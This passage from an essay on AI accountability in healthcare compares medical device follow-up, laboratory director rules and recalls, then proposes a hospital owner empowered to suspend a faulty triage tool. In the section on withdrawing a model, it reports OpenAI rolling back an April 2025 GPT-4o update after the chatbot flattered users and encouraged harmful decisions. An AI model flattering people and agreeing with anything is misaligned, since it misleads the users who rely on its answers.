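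Only nine patients, or 1.5%, were unaccounted for. The physician assistant used an ordinary spreadsheet, and the hospital hired no one new. An assistant called people who missed the three-month visit and wrote to those who did not answer. The same department ran the clinic and removed the filters, so it could schedule a removal itself once a doctor approved it.

Tracking does not always work this well. *Inferior Vena Cava Filter in Cancer-Associated Thrombosis* describes a centre that lost touch with nearly half its patients despite strict follow-up by post and phone. About a quarter refused filter removal because another doctor had given them inaccurate advice.

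The Kentucky, Colorado and New Orleans studies all make before-and-after comparisons, so better devices, new staff or growing publicity about the risks could explain part of the improvement. Brown and colleagues also suspect that hospitals with low removal rates are less willing to publish them. The studies mostly show that more filters came out, not that fewer patients came to harm, and in New Orleans complications were no less common after the programme began.

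### The laboratory director

Some people interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* would like to copy the rules for medical laboratories. One informaticist explains that a US laboratory has to do its own check of a test even if the FDA has approved it and another institution has shown that it works. Each certified laboratory also has a named director, who is the single point of contact for inspectors.

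The federal rule for laboratories that run the most complex tests makes the director responsible for overall operation and for employing competent staff (eCFR, *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*). If several people qualify as director, the laboratory must name one who accepts ultimate responsibility. The director can delegate many tasks but must make sure that others do them properly, according to a chart from the accreditation body ACHC (*Delegation of Laboratory Director Responsibilities*, 2022). According to COLA (2024), another accreditor, the director must also make sure that the laboratory's checks are good enough to establish each test's accuracy and precision.

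Under a similar rule, the hospital could not excuse the interpreter fault by pointing to the software firm's tests at other hospitals. A named director would have to show that the tool worked for the hospital's own patients. The firm would still be responsible for its product, as the maker of a laboratory test is.

A laboratory has an easier job in some respects. It can test itself on a sample with a known result, whereas a clinician has to judge whether a triage score was right. A test kit also does not usually change overnight through a supplier's remote update. Federal inspectors check laboratories, but the informaticist noted that the agency behind the inspections had not yet taken on AI. Without inspections, a director could sign the forms and do little else.

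Even a conscientious director may not be on site often. One person can direct several laboratories, and since December 2024 directors have had to make at least two documented visits a year to each. At 4 extra missed patients a month, the interpreter fault would affect 24 people between visits six months apart.

It is hard to tell whether naming a director makes test results more accurate, because all laboratories of this kind must have one and there is no similar group to compare them with. One computer scientist who spoke to Owens and colleagues preferred a team that included patients and nurses to a single decision-maker, so that if a decision turned out badly they could "all share the blame together". Such a team might well have thought of interpreters before the system went live, but it can advise a director who remains responsible for acting on what it finds.

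### Withdrawing a model and finding the people it affected

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm from AI supply chains. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention avoids it. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often each response occurs. It helps explain why one owner may not be enough, since the party that can stop a fault fastest often cannot correct the harm already done.

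OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows how quickly a developer can act. The company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It later explained that its tests had looked good and a small group of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway.

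Because OpenAI ran both the model and the chatbot, it could make the change for everyone without asking customers to install anything. The change stopped new answers of this kind, but it could not help someone who had already left a job or fallen out with a relative after the chatbot encouraged them to.

Restoring an old version also helps only if the old version was better. It would help in the triage case if the model company's change in month four caused the fault, but not if the software firm's cut-off was wrong from the start. Moving to another supplier is harder still. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a product built around the quirks of one model can be expensive to transfer to another, which weakens the customer's position when it asks for a repair.

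Medical device recalls are a more formal way to correct faults. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This figure reflects how soon after authorisation companies acted, but not how long customers then waited for a working device. A recall also doesn't always take a product off the market, because the FDA counts corrections such as software updates as recalls too.

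The hospital still has to find out which of its patients the triage tool harmed. Suppose that each month 150 patients who speak through an interpreter get a low score, and that most of those scores are correct. Over seven months, that makes 1,050 records to review. At 15 minutes each, a nurse would need about 260 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. The hospital then has to contact the patients who may still need treatment, some of whom will have moved or changed their phone number.

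The software firm could shorten the work by rescoring the stored notes with a corrected tool. If 200 of the 1,050 scores changed, the nurse could review those first, in about 50 hours. She should still check a random sample of the other 850, because the corrected tool may have missed some of the same patients as the original. The firm cannot do this review alone, since it does not know what happened to the patients or how to reach them. So each organisation needs somebody in charge of its share of the repair, and one of those two people has to coordinate. The person at the hospital seems the better choice, because the hospital can switch the tool off and already has a relationship with the patients.

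### An owner without the power to act

Suppose a hospital makes its quality nurse the owner of the triage tool but changes nothing else. She sees the monthly miss rates and notices the problem with interpreters. But the software firm will not tell her whether the model has changed, the manager who bought the tool refuses to suspend it while waiting times are down, and nobody will pay for a review of old records. When a patient sues, the hospital can produce a document naming her as responsible. She would be a scapegoat, and the next fault would last just as long.

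The filter programmes that did better gave their owners more than a title. The Colorado team could decide on a removal, and the Pennsylvania team had patients' contact details, a clinic and doctors who could do the procedure. For the triage tool, the hospital's owner would need to be able to:

- see the version history, the stored notes and scores, and what later happened to patients;
- suspend the tool, for everyone or for one group, without permission from the managers who bought it;
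- spend money on reviewing records and tracing the people affected;
- require the software firm to answer questions and correct faults by a set date, with a financial penalty in the contract if it does not;
- report to the hospital's board, and hand over to a deputy when away.

A tool's owner who can suspend it has a reason to do so at the first bad figure if the hospital blames her for every missed patient but never for a long queue. Nurses would then have to score everyone by hand, and some seriously ill patients might wait longer than they would have with the faulty tool. The hospital should therefore judge her on waiting times as well, and give her the option of suspending the tool just for patients who need an interpreter, so that nurses have far fewer people to score.

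These powers also cost money, and a small hospital could not give every tool its own owner. One person could look after several tools, or a group of hospitals could share an owner, much as laboratories share directors. The hospital would still need someone on site who could suspend a tool the same day.

A large hospital group could test this arrangement better than any of the filter studies did. It could give half of its hospitals, chosen at random, a named owner with these powers and leave committees in charge at the rest. It could then compare how long the two sets of hospitals took to correct each fault and how many affected patients they reached.
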